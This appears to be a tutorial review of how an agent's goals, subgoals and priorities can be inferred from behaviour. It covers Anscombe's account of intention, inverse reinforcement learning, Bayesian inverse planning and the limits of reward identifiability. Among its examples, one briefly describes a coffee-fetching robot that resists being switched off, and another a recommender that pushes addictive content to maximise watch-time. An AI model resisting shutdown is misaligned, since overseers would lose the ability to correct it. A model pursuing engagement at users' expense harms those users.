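# Inferring an agent's goals, subgoals and priorities from its behaviour, and why the evidence leaves them underdetermined

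## Goals, subgoals and priorities as things to be inferred

Goal inference is the task of working out an agent's goals from its behaviour. The agent may be a person, an animal or a machine. The observer sees its actions and circumstances but not its internal workings. People infer goals all day without noticing, and psychologists, economists and computer scientists have built formal versions of the task. The best known in machine learning is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a family of methods that infer a *reward*, a numerical stand-in for what the agent wants, from its behaviour. Identifying a single goal is rarely enough, because most actions serve a goal that may itself serve another. The observer also has to infer how the goals are related and which takes priority when two conflict.

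### One movement, several answers to "why?"

The classic example of such nesting comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man is moving his arm up and down, which works a pump that fills the cistern of a house. Someone has poisoned the source of the water. The people in the house are party chiefs engaged in mass murder, and the poisoner has told the man about the poison and about his hope that better men will take power once the chiefs are dead. If asked why he is moving his arm, the man can answer that he is pumping. If asked further, he can say that he is pumping to fill the cistern, and filling the cistern to poison the household. Every answer is true, and each gives an intention the man has in doing what the previous one describes.

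Many other true descriptions of what the man is doing are not part of the series. His moving arm casts a face-like shadow on a rockery, and the pump clicks out a noticeable rhythm. God and the Good Life's *Anscombe’s Intention*, a teaching essay that reprints the passage, applies Anscombe's test to the clicking. When asked why he is tapping out that rhythm, the man replies that he didn't realise he was. An observer who listed all the effects of the pumping would therefore include many that he did not intend.

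On the reading in Speaks (2004), *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, the man performs one action under a series of descriptions, and we may say he has either one intention or four. Either count will do for an observer. It is harder to tell how far up the series the man's goals go. In one of Anscombe's variants, he knows about the poison but says that he didn't care about it and was only doing his job of pumping. His arm goes up and down exactly as before, but now the poisoning is something he knowingly brings about and no part of why he pumps. Anscombe goes on to ask whether a man can settle what he intends just by saying so, and the same question arises for any observer inclined to take the agent's word for it.

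Watching the two men pump for longer will not tell them apart, but a change in their circumstances might. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes, roughly, that an agent intended an outcome if some other action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were guaranteed the money anyway, he would no longer want the fire, but if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would want the fire as much as ever. So he intended to get the money, and the destruction of the car was a side effect. Similarly, if both men at the pump learned that the household would die tonight whatever they did, the poisoner would have no more reason to pump, while the man who is only doing his job would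 carry on.

The test is a good one, but it has two limitations. It depends on what the agent would do in a situation that has not occurred, so the observer must create that situation or guess. It also assumes that the agent would adjust sensibly to the change. For example, the test would mistake a would-be poisoner who kept pumping out of habit for an honest workman. Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural test agrees with a definition based on the agent's own beliefs and wants, but their proof assumes that the agent is "robustly optimal".

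### Parts, means and instances

A *goal hierarchy* is a set of goals together with the relations among them, in which one goal serves, contains or specifies another. The term is convenient but slightly misleading, because these three relations behave differently.

One action can be part of another, as chopping onions is part of making soup. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* describes Candace Vogler's theory of action, which starts from this relation. To make a salad, you might chop nuts, slice persimmons, add watercress and toss it all with dressing. Each step makes sense as a step towards the finished salad, where the action stops, and someone who goes on chopping nuts after that has lost track of what they were doing. An observer who has recognised the whole action can predict the remaining steps and when they will end.

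Fetching a key to open a door, by contrast, is a means to the open door and not part of it. If the door is already open, an agent that only wants to get through will ignore the key, and if the key is missing, it may try a window. Ward and colleagues describe a coffee-fetching robot that uses several such means. It acquires beans, operates the espresso machine and resists attempts to switch it off before it has fetched the coffee. If the result of any of these steps were guaranteed anyway, the robot could skip that step.

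The key and the beans are *instrumental* goals, which the agent wants for what they lead to. A *terminal* goal is one it wants for itself. In Anscombe's account, one can keep asking "what for?" until the agent says in what way the thing is desirable, after which there is no point in asking again. A goal can be both instrumental and terminal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire gives the example of a father who wants his child's welfare partly for the child's own sake and partly because he would lose sleep otherwise.

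Suppose someone who wants to keep the house in order also wants to water the plants today. Watering them is part of keeping the house in order, not a means to an orderly house later. The entry on desire calls this kind of want a *realizer* desire. Its example is a person who holds back from yelling at a drunk in the street because he wants to be civil. Holding back is an instance of civility, whereas fetching a key is a means to opening a door. The general aim in such cases is often a *standing goal*, which persists across occasions and has no finishing point. It gives rise to particular goals on each occasion, such as watering the plants today and perhaps dusting tomorrow.

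Researchers on how people and machines recognise activities have long distinguished some of these relations. *Event structure in perception and conception* (Zacks and Tversky, 2001) separates hierarchies of events by parts, which it calls partonomies, from hierarchies by kinds, or taxonomies. Kautz's plan recogniser, a program that infers which plan an agent is carrying out, uses a library of event types with separate entries for abstraction, specialisation and function.

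Real cases mix the relations. At the pump, moving the arm is operating the pump, whereas filling the cistern leads to the deaths because somebody drinks the water. The structure also need not be a tree with one reason above each action, since an action can serve several goals at once. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) describes a restaurant kitchen in which a cook sent to get two raw eggs is helping to make both a frittata and a soufflé. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get the tax deduction. She would keep her money if she could have only one of these, so no single one of them is the reason for her gift.

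### Priority

A *priority ordering* ranks goals by which one prevails when two cannot both be met. It is separate from the hierarchy of goals and subgoals, so knowing the hierarchy doesn't tell an observer which goal matters more. Suppose a woman waters her plants every morning and makes soup every evening. An observer could watch her for a year and learn both habits in detail without learning which she would give up. To learn that, the observer needs to see her on a day when she has twenty minutes before a train and can do only one.

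The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes this in its usual definition of the strength of a desire. One desire is stronger than another if the agent is disposed to act on it when all else is equal and the agent believes that a distinct action would satisfy each desire and that it cannot satisfy both. These conditions are demanding, and if the woman thinks a neighbour will water the plants, her choice of soup is not evidence that soup is her higher priority.

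A goal's position in the hierarchy is a poor guide to its priority. Fetching a key is only a subgoal, but when a child is locked behind the door it takes priority over making soup, because its urgency comes from the goal it serves. How someone resolves a single conflict between goals is also weak evidence of their priorities. The same entry points out that a parent may be less ready to act for a child when sleepy or in low spirits, even though the parent wants the child's welfare just as much.

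### States, policies, rewards and values

To turn any of this into a calculation, the observer needs to describe the agent's situation, usually as a Markov decision process. A *state* is everything about the situation that affects what can happen next, an *action* is something the agent can do in that state, and a set of probabilities gives how likely each action is to lead to each possible next state. Baker and colleagues use golf as an example. The state includes the current hole, the score and the position of the ball. An action is a choice of club and shot, and the probabilities account for the chance that a difficult shot goes astray.

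By deciding what counts as an action, the modeller settles a question on which philosophers disagree, which is whether there is a smallest intentional action. Anscombe thinks the man at the pump moves his arm intentionally but does not intentionally flex his muscles, because he cannot say how he flexes them. Michael Thompson thinks there is no smallest intentional action, according to Speaks (2009) in *Naive and sophisticated action theories*. In his view, whenever someone does something intentionally, there is some other thing they are doing because they are doing the first, and he accepts that this gives infinitely many intentional actions. Baker and colleagues avoid the issue by stipulating that the agents in their mazes can stay put or move in one of eight directions, and they do not divide these actions further.

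A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. A *reward* is a number for how good a state or step is to the agent in itself. It can be negative, as in golf, where each stroke has a reward of −1. Agents usually care less about rewards that come later, and *discounting* captures this by multiplying a reward by a factor below 1 for each step of delay. The *value* of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there onward.

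A corridor with a locked door can show how goals, subgoals and priorities fit together. The agent starts without the key. At each step it can wait or make progress, which means fetching the key if it doesn't have it and opening the door if it does. Opening the door gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and nothing else gives any reward. The discount factor is 0.9.

- With the key in hand, the agent can open the door at once, so the value of that state is 10.
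- Without the key, it is one step further away, so the value is 0.9 × 10 = 9.
- If it waits for a step before fetching the key, it can expect only 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

So the best policy is to fetch the key and then open the door. Holding the key has a value of 10 but a reward of zero. The agent goes straight for the key because of that value, but an observer could easily mistake the value for reward, and so mistake an instrumental goal for a terminal one.

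### Too little data, and data of the wrong kind

An observer can fail to know what an agent wants in two different ways, and another of Anscombe's examples helps to separate them. A detective follows a man with a shopping list round a shop and writes down what he buys. Suppose the man buys butter on three of four trips. The best estimate is that he buys butter 75% of the time, but the standard error is about 22 percentage points, so the estimate is of little use. After ten thousand trips, the standard error is down to about 0.4 points. The detective's ignorance in this case comes from scarce data, and more of the same observation removes it.

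The detective still does not know whether the man eats the butter himself or buys it for a neighbour. If both aims would send him to the same shelf equally often, watching ten thousand trips would not settle the question any better than watching four. This problem is called *underdetermination*. The rival answers predict the same data, so more data of that kind cannot distinguish them. The corridor example has the same problem, since an agent that also got a reward of 1 for picking up the key would follow exactly the same policy.

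A goal or reward is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely, and *partially identifiable* if such data would only narrow it to a set of candidates. Identifiability therefore depends on the kind of data. Unlimited observation of an agent in one environment reveals only its policy there. Following the man home to see who eats the butter is a different kind of observation, and it may well identify his goal.

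Identifiability also depends on what the observer assumes about the agent. To infer a man's shopping list from his purchases, a detective must assume something about how lists turn into purchases, including how often the man picks up the wrong item. If the list says butter and the man picks up margarine, he has made a mistake, but the detective who records "margarine" has not. An assumption about how goals produce actions is called a *behaviour model*, and every method of goal inference has one, stated or not. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that under most such models several rewards are consistent with any given policy. They add that the models in common use are rather simple, typically some form of noisy optimality, and that no realistic model of human behaviour will be entirely free of error.

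### Who needs the inference

How much the ambiguity matters depends on how the observer will use the inferred goals. Engineers often use IRL because demonstrating a behaviour is easier than writing down a reward that reliably produces it. If the aim is a machine that copies the demonstrator, Skalse and Abate note, it hardly matters whether the inferred reward is the demonstrator's real one, as long as it helps with the copying. It does matter for an assistant that is meant to learn what a person wants and then act on it in situations the person never demonstrated. For example, if a person buys butter for a neighbour, a shopping assistant should stop ordering it when the neighbour moves away, but not if the person buys it for themselves.

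Psychologists instead treat the inference itself as the behaviour to explain. Baker and colleagues begin with the example of a woman who is walking down the street, pauses, turns and runs the other way. She may be behaving erratically, she may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have posted a letter and be heading to her next errand. People come up with such explanations at once, from a few seconds of evidence. Some of this ability appears by six months of age, when infants treat simple human motions as directed at goals.

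People who evaluate AI systems also want to know what a system is pursuing. Ward and colleagues give the example of a recommender that scores a point whenever its user watches something. The user will watch anything that matches their taste and anything addictive, so recommending either kind of content earns the same perfect score. An evaluator who saw only the addictive recommendations might conclude that the system aims at addiction, when its goal is watch-time, which could equally have led it to recommend content that matches the user's taste. So one policy can fit many goals, and one goal can also fit more than one policy.

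An observer who wants the whole structure has a series of questions to answer, and it makes sense to start with the simplest case and give up its assumptions one at a time:

1. If the agent has a single goal and a known behaviour model, which goal best explains its actions?
2. Which other rewards would have produced the same behaviour, and what further observations would separate them?
3. Within one episode, which actions belong together, and what are the subgoals?
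4. Which aims persist from one occasion to the next, and which of them does the agent want for themselves?
5. When two goals conflict, which takes priority?
6. How do the answers change if the observer does not know what the agent believes or how well it plans?
7. Do the same methods work on language models, which can also talk about their goals?
8. If a goal hierarchy fits everything the agent has done, what does that entitle the observer to say about the agent, given that philosophers disagree over whether there is any further fact to find?

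## Inferring one goal from a sequence of actions

Take an agent that has a single goal, knows its surroundings and is heading for one of a few places that the observer can list. To infer the goal, the observer runs a prediction backwards. They work out how the agent would probably behave if it had each goal in turn, and then favour the goals that made its actual behaviour likely. Baker and colleagues call this inverse planning. It takes four steps:

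1. List the candidate goals and give each a *prior*, the probability it had before the agent did anything.
2. Choose a behaviour model that gives each action a probability under each goal.
3. Compute the *likelihood* of each goal, which is the probability of the observed actions if the agent has that goal.
4. Multiply each goal's prior by its likelihood and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

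Step 4 is Bayes' rule, and the resulting numbers are the *posterior* probabilities of the goals.

### A turn at a junction

An agent reaches a junction on its way to either A or B. Turning left gets it to A in 3 minutes or to B in 5, and turning right gets it to A in 5 minutes or to B in 3. The observer thinks the two goals are equally likely and assumes that the agent is *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that it chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value), where value is the travel time in minutes with a minus sign. The rationality parameter β controls how reliably the agent picks the better option. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and when β is large it almost always takes the faster route.

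With β = 1, an agent going to A turns left with probability e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁵) = 0.88, and an agent going to B does so with probability 0.12. The priors are equal, so the posterior for A after one left turn is 0.88. If the agent meets a second junction with the same costs and turns left again, the likelihoods multiply to 0.776 for A and 0.014 for B, and the posterior for A rises to 0.98.

With β = 0.2, the same two turns raise the probability of A to only 0.60 and then 0.69. Each left turn multiplies the odds on A by e^(2β), which is about 7.4 when β = 1 and about 1.5 when β = 0.2. An observer who assumes β = 0.2 would need to see ten left turns to become as confident as one who assumes β = 1 is after two. The agent's actions are the same in both calculations, so the difference in confidence comes entirely from what the observer assumed about the agent's rationality.

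The inference also depends on the prior. If the observer had given A only a 10% chance beforehand, one left turn at β = 1 would raise it to 45%, and B would still be more likely.

The observer can also use the posterior to make predictions and check them. With equal priors and β = 1, an agent that has turned left once will turn left again at the next junction with probability 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.79.

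### Choosing the behaviour model

The simplest behaviour model is that the agent always does what is best for it. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), which gave IRL its first algorithms, makes this assumption. It considers every way of assigning rewards to the environment's states, rather than a short list of goals. An assignment passes the test if, in every state, the agent's action leads to a next state with at least as high an expected value as any other action would. The current state's reward does not affect the comparison because the agent collects it whatever it does next, as Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show. For a fixed policy, the values are a linear function of the rewards, so the test is a set of linear inequalities, which a computer can solve quickly.

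Optimal choice is a reasonable assumption for a machine that has finished training on a simple task, and it means the observer doesn't have to choose β. But it doesn't allow for mistakes. If an agent turned left at one junction and right at the next, its behaviour would have a likelihood of zero under both A and B. The assumption also doesn't rule out a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every action optimal and so fits any behaviour. Ng and Russell therefore add a rule of thumb that favours rewards under which the observed policy does much better than the alternatives.

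Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use Boltzmann-rational choice instead. They define an action's value as the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and behaves optimally from then on. Under this model, a slip lowers the probability of a goal without ruling it out, and slips that lose more reward lower it further. They offer little defence of the exponential form beyond its being easy to reason with. They also assume that the agent is not exploring and that its policy does not change over time, which would be wrong for someone learning their way around a new city.

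Their method returns a probability distribution over rewards. They think a single answer would be misleading, and give a four-state example in which at least three kinds of reward, each highest at a different state, explain the same policy. The result therefore depends heavily on the prior. For a task with a definite goal, they suggest a prior under which most states have low rewards and a few have high ones. They also prove that Ng and Russell's method is a special case of their own. Ng and Russell's method finds the most probable reward when the agent is optimal, the observer knows its whole policy, and the prior favours rewards close to zero. Ng and Russell's rule of thumb therefore amounts to a prior, though they did not present it as one.

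In simulations with between 10 and 1,000 states, Ramachandran and Amir's method recovered rewards closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's did. The simulated agents either had not quite learned the best policy or looked only a limited number of steps ahead, so one would expect Ramachandran and Amir's method, which tolerates mistakes, to do better.

### Choosing among whole routes

When an agent makes several Boltzmann-rational choices in a row, it can favour one of several equally good routes only because of where the roads fork. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives an example with three equally good routes between two places. At the start, the driver can take either route 3 or a road that later splits into routes 1 and 2. These two options have the same value, so the driver takes route 3 half the time and each of the others a quarter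 of the time. The preference can be different on the way back.

Ziebart and colleagues avoid this by assigning probabilities to whole routes. They describe each route by its *features*, such as miles of interstate and number of left turns, and define its reward as a weighted sum of these. Many probability distributions over routes would match the average features of the driver's observed trips. They choose the one with the maximum *entropy*, which is the most spread out. When each action has only one possible outcome, this makes a route's probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, and each of the three routes gets a probability of one third. When outcomes depend partly on chance, they use an approximation that assumes this randomness has little effect on the agent's behaviour.

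The algorithm finds the weights by repeatedly adjusting them in the direction of a *gradient*, which here is the observed average of each feature minus the average that the current weights predict. Suppose a driver can get to work by interstate or by back roads, and takes the interstate on eight days out of ten. The only feature is whether the route uses the interstate.

- With a weight of 0, the model predicts the interstate half the time. The gradient is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the weight goes up.
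- With a weight of 1, it predicts the interstate 73% of the time, and the gradient has shrunk to 0.07.
- With a weight of 1.39, it predicts 80%, the gradient is zero, and the procedure stops.

Once the features match, the fitted model earns the same reward on average as the driver, as long as the driver's reward depends only on those features. This holds whatever the driver's true weights are, so it doesn't show that the fitted weights are right.

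Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 12 weeks of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles. They described the roads with 22 features. For each of 7,403 held-out trips, they gave each model the start and destination and compared its most probable route with the one the driver took. Their model's routes matched the drivers' for 78.8% of the distance on average, compared with 77.3% for a model of choices at each junction and 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route. The improvement over the junction-by-junction model is statistically significant but small, so the simpler model is nearly as good if the only aim is to predict taxi routes.

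We can also get the maximum entropy answer one junction at a time by changing how the agent values the future. A junction's value becomes the logarithm of the summed exponentials of its options' values, instead of the value of its best option. If each of the three routes is worth r, the road that later splits is worth log(eʳ + eʳ) = r + log 2, while route 3 is worth r. The driver then has a two-thirds chance of taking the road that splits, and each route has a one-third chance.

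Economists had been using this rule since the 1980s in models called dynamic discrete choice. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that, with suitable scaling, the economists' model and the maximum entropy model give the same policy for the same reward. The two models explain the randomness in the agent's choices differently. In the economists' model, the agent always picks the best option, but each option has a momentary bonus or penalty that the agent knows about and the observer does not. In the maximum entropy model, the agent gets extra reward for keeping its choices random. No amount of data on states and actions can distinguish these explanations, so an observer who sees a driver take the slow road cannot tell whether the driver chose partly at random or had a reason to prefer it that morning.

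Most later work has fitted such models to much larger problems. Kang traces this work from adversarial IRL in 2017 through IQ-Learn in 2021 to a gradient-based method from 2025 that learns from a fixed log of decisions. Prediction has improved more than knowledge of what people want. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) reviews work on travel behaviour up to August 2026 and finds good evidence that these methods can plan across whole road networks and learn rewards that depend on context. It finds much less evidence that the learned rewards carry over to a new network or predict how drivers respond to an actual intervention.

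### Comparing the calculation with human judgement

Baker and colleagues tested whether people infer goals in roughly this way. They showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a grid towards one of three lettered goals, and told them the dots were intelligent aliens. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. The animation paused partway, and each person rated how likely each goal was.

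The gap in the wall changed what people inferred from the same path. Goal A was in the upper right corner, goal B was in the lower right, and the wall rose from the bottom edge. If the wall was solid, an alien going to either goal had to go round the top, and people rated the two goals about equally likely until it had passed the wall. If there was a gap, an alien going to B could have taken a short cut through it. When people saw the alien go round the top anyway, they thought B much less likely. The inverse planning model gives the same result, because the likelihood of an action depends on what else the agent could have done.

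Baker and colleagues compared people's ratings with four models, all of which use Boltzmann-rational choice. In the first, the alien has one fixed goal. In the second, it can change its goal along the way, and in the third, it can have a subgoal on the way to its final goal. The fourth is a crude rule based only on the alien's latest move. The table gives each model's correlation with people's judgements in three experiments.

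| Model | Goal during the path | Goal at an earlier point | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The crude rule's 0.96 in the first experiment means that most of the animations were easy enough for almost any sensible rule to get right. The exceptions were animations in which the alien had passed a wall with a gap and its latest move pointed equally towards A and B. If it had gone round the wall rather than through the gap, people thought A nearly twice as likely as B, whereas the crude rule rated them about the same. If it then turned towards B, people switched to B at once, but the fixed-goal model still favoured A.

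In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the alien had in mind at an earlier point. The fixed-goal and subgoal models have to give the same answer at every point along a path, so they did badly.

In the third experiment, 23 people saw up to four complete paths by the same alien and then predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. If it had made a large detour through the same square from several different starts, they expected it to do so again. Only the subgoal model matched their predictions well.

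Baker and colleagues point out that an observer who adds a subgoal at every bend can fit any path as closely as they like. Bayes' rule limits this because more complicated goals get lower priors. A single detour from someone's usual route home is probably just wandering, but a detour of a few blocks at the same place every day is probably a stop for groceries. Recovering the structure of a whole task involves the same trade-off between fit and simplicity.

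These correlations are high, and they were measured on judgements that had not been used to set the models' parameters. But in the first experiment, the experimenters told participants that each alien was heading for a goal and marked the possible goals on the screen, so participants did not have to work these out. The experimenters also drew the paths themselves. The results are good evidence that people reason about simple movements much as the models do, but they cannot show how often either would be right about a real agent.

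### Inferring goals from failed plans

A Boltzmann-rational agent may choose a bad option, but its choices depend on values that take perfect planning to compute. People often make mistakes because they haven't planned far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models this with an agent that searches for a plan until it has examined a randomly chosen number of possible states. The agent then follows its partial plan to the most promising state it found and searches again from there. It also replans if something unexpected happens.

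Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS) infers an agent's goal by keeping a set of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. When the agent takes a step, SIPS extends any plan that has run out and gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the step. It drops unlikely hypotheses but can bring back a discarded goal that starts to look plausible. The observer doesn't have to work out a complete policy for every goal in advance.

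One environment used to test SIPS is a maze with three gems behind locked doors, where each key works only once. In one example, the agent wants the blue gem, which is behind two doors. It uses its only key on the first door and gets stuck, when it should have collected two more keys first. A perfect planner that wanted the blue gem would never have done this. SIPS still infers the right goal, because an agent that does not look far ahead might well open the door that brings it closer to the gem.

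In a pilot study with only eight people, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked participants to infer the goals behind ten paths, six of which were inefficient or failed. SIPS's inferences had a correlation of 0.89 with their average judgements, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian IRL with Boltzmann-rational choice. In one path, the agent turned back to fetch a second key that it needed only for the blue gem. People and SIPS then judged the blue gem to be the more likely goal, but the Boltzmann-rational model still favoured the yellow gem because it assigns a fairly high probability to turning back by mistake.

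The accuracy results are more mixed. Ordinary Bayesian IRL could not finish its calculations in three of the four test environments, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also ran a version that was given the agent's path in advance. In the gem maze, a quarter of the way through the path, SIPS ranked the true goal first in 74% of cases, compared with 44% for this privileged version. Three-quarters of the way through, SIPS was still at 74%, but the privileged version had reached 80%. The privileged version was also more accurate at that stage in the other three environments. The main advantages of SIPS are therefore that it doesn't need the path in advance and uses much less computation, averaging 0.86 seconds per step in the gem maze, compared with 154 for ordinary Bayesian IRL.

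The inefficient paths in these tests came from the same model of planning that SIPS assumes, which made the goals easier to infer. But SIPS also worked on paths from five human volunteers. Three-quarters of the way through these paths, it ranked the true goal first in 79% of cases in the gem maze and 73% in a word-building task with five possible goals.

### Goals that are not on the list

SIPS had between 3 and 20 possible goals, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list as a limitation because people can have any number of goals. In *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) allow much richer goals by writing each one as a small program that awards points. They asked people to invent games in which the player launches a ball at various objects, and collected 394 games. One game gave 10 points for landing the ball in a basket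 and 2 for breaking a box.

To work out which game someone was playing, Davidson and colleagues calculated the score of every possible shot in each game. They smoothed the scores so that near misses would get some credit, and turned them into probabilities with a Boltzmann rule. Given at least six shots by one player, the method identified the right game more often than chance, whether there were two candidate games or eight. But the right game was always among the candidates, and Davidson and colleagues leave inferring a goal without such a list to future work.

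Bayes' rule cannot identify a goal that is missing from the list of candidates, because that goal in effect has a prior of zero, and zero times any likelihood is zero. The probabilities of the listed goals still add up to 1, so the output looks just as certain as it would if the list were complete.

IRL has this problem too, even though it considers every possible reward in the environment, because the observer still decides which states and features to include. For example, none of the 22 features in the taxi study recorded whether a street floods, so if a driver avoided a narrow street for that reason, the model might represent him as disliking narrow streets. Tran and colleagues warn that a flexible reward can similarly represent the effects of congestion, unavailable routes and data errors as preferences. They add that leaving out routes the traveller could have taken can also bias the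 results, so the observer needs to list the possible actions as carefully as the possible goals.

Behaviour can also look like noise when a model leaves out the reason for it. In the first maze experiment, the fixed-goal model fitted people's judgements best with β = 0.5, while the changing-goal model did so with β = 2. The lower value implies that the alien chose much more erratically, because the fixed-goal model could not represent a change of goal.

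An observer can guard against some of these errors by adding a "none of these" entry to the list, such as an agent that turns left or right at random. Suppose that, at the junction, A, B and aimless wandering are equally likely at first, with β = 1. If the agent turns left and then right, wandering becomes the most likely explanation, at 54%, which is a sign that the list may be incomplete.

The warning only works if the missing goal leads to behaviour that is unlikely under all the listed goals. Suppose a third place, C, is a little beyond A, and turning left shortens the trip to each by the same amount. If C had been on the list with the same prior as A and B, the probability of A after two left turns would have been just under 50% instead of 98%. An observer who never thought of C couldn't detect this from the agent's turns, because an agent going to C makes the same turns, with the same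 probabilities, as one going to A.

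## Which rewards fit the same behaviour, and what observations separate them

Suppose an observer considers every possible reward, knows exactly how the agent turns rewards into actions, and learns its whole policy by watching it for ever. Infinitely many rewards would still fit the agent's behaviour. Some differ only in ways that could never affect what the agent does. Others would lead to quite different behaviour if the environment changed, and the observer can often find a situation that distinguishes them.

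### Constants and units

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the harmless kind of ambiguity *representational*. If an agent gets rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states, subtracting 1 from each and dividing by 3 gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. An optimal agent acts the same way under both sets of numbers. Amin and Singh put every reward on a scale from 0 to 1 and then consider only *experimental* unidentifiability, which arises when two rewards would produce different behaviour in some environment but produce the same behaviour in the environments the observer has tried.

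Adding a constant to the reward is harmless only if the agent cannot affect how long it receives that constant. In the corridor with the locked door, opening the door gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. If the agent also received 2 at every step until then, opening the door would be worth 12, but waiting for ever would be worth 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20, so the agent would never open the door.

Rescaling rewards does not change an optimal agent's behaviour, but doubling them makes a Boltzmann-rational agent pick the better option more reliably. An observer can detect this only if they know the rationality parameter β, because doubling the rewards and halving β leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) therefore set β to 1 and measure rewards in the resulting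 units.

Watching an optimal agent in more environments never rules out a reward that is the same everywhere, which would make the agent indifferent between all its actions. Amin and Singh therefore require their method to find the right reward only when the agent is not indifferent to everything. The problem is smaller with a noisy agent, because an indifferent one would choose its actions at random, so any steady preference rules out indifference.

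### Potential shaping

*Potential shaping* changes a reward more drastically. It gives each state a number, called its potential. At every step, it adds the next state's discounted potential to the reward and subtracts the current state's potential. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch recount in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021).

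Suppose that, in the corridor, holding the key has a potential of 5 and every other state has a potential of 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, fetching the key adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the reward. Opening the door reduces the reward by 5, but one step later, so the loss discounted to the start is also 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The two cancel, and the plan of fetching the key and opening the door is still worth 9. An agent that holds the key for ever instead loses 0.5 at each step, and these losses, discounted to the start, also total 4.5. No behaviour produces a net gain or loss from the potentials.

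A plain bonus for picking up the key lacks this protection, although it too cannot be detected in the original corridor. Suppose the bonus is 3 and the agent can also put the key down. An agent holding the key would then do better to keep dropping it and picking it up forever, which is worth about 14, than to open the door, which is worth 10. The observer could therefore detect the bonus by letting the agent drop the key. This would not reveal the potential of 5, because dropping the key would subtract as much reward as picking it up had added, after discounting for the delay.

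### All the rewards behind one policy

Cao and colleagues give a formula for every reward that fits a given policy when the agent follows the maximum entropy model. Take any function v that assigns a number to each state. Then the reward

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) − γE[v(s′)] + v(s)

produces the policy π, and every reward that produces π has this form. Here s′ is the next state, E is the average over possible next states and γ is the discount factor. The number λ is the weight the agent gives to keeping its choices random, which plays the role of 1/β.

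The formula works because the policy determines only the difference between each action's value and the state's value, which is λ log π(a|s). An action's value combines its immediate reward with what the agent expects to get later. To separate the two, the observer would need to know what each state is worth to the agent. The policy contains no information about that, so any choice of v fits it.

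We can also see this by counting. With 100 states and 4 actions, a reward consists of 400 numbers. The four action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy has only 300 independent numbers. This leaves 100 free, one for each state.

Suppose a dog is in a hallway with a flap to the garden. The flap opens only outwards, so once the dog goes out it stays out. At each step in the hallway, the dog goes out with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays in the hallway. Let λ = 1 and γ = 0.9.

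- **Reward A** comes from setting v to 0 everywhere. Going out has a reward of log 0.8 = −0.22, staying has a reward of log 0.2 = −1.61, and being in the garden has a reward of 0.
- **Reward B** comes from setting v to 16.09 in the hallway and 20 in the garden. Going out has a reward of −0.22 − 0.9 × 20 + 16.09 = −2.13, staying has a reward of −1.61 − 0.9 × 16.09 + 16.09 = 0, and being in the garden has a reward of 20 − 0.9 × 20 = 2 per step.

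A dog with reward A dislikes the hallway and gets nothing from the garden. A dog with reward B doesn't mind the hallway and hates squeezing through the flap, but loves the garden. Both go out with probability 0.8, so you could never tell which was which by watching them in this house.

Now suppose someone moves the flap so that it leads to an empty shed that has a reward of 0 and that the dog cannot leave. With reward A, the dog still goes through with probability 0.8, but with reward B the probability drops to about 0.06.

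The second figure assumes that the −2.13 applies to the flap wherever it leads. In the original house the flap always led to the garden, so the observer has no evidence for this assumption either. Skalse and Abate let a reward depend on the next state as well as the action, because two rewards equivalent under one set of transition probabilities may not be equivalent under another.

Reward A treats the dog as if it cared only about the present moment. Cao and colleagues argue that many IRL methods tacitly assume this. The assumption is a legitimate choice of v, but nothing in the dog's behaviour supports A over B.

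Larger problems have the same ambiguity. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove a similar theorem for fixed-length tasks with continuous states and actions, like those of a robot arm. It shows that unlimited demonstrations determine the reward only up to potential shaping and changes to the reward in situations that have no chance of arising.

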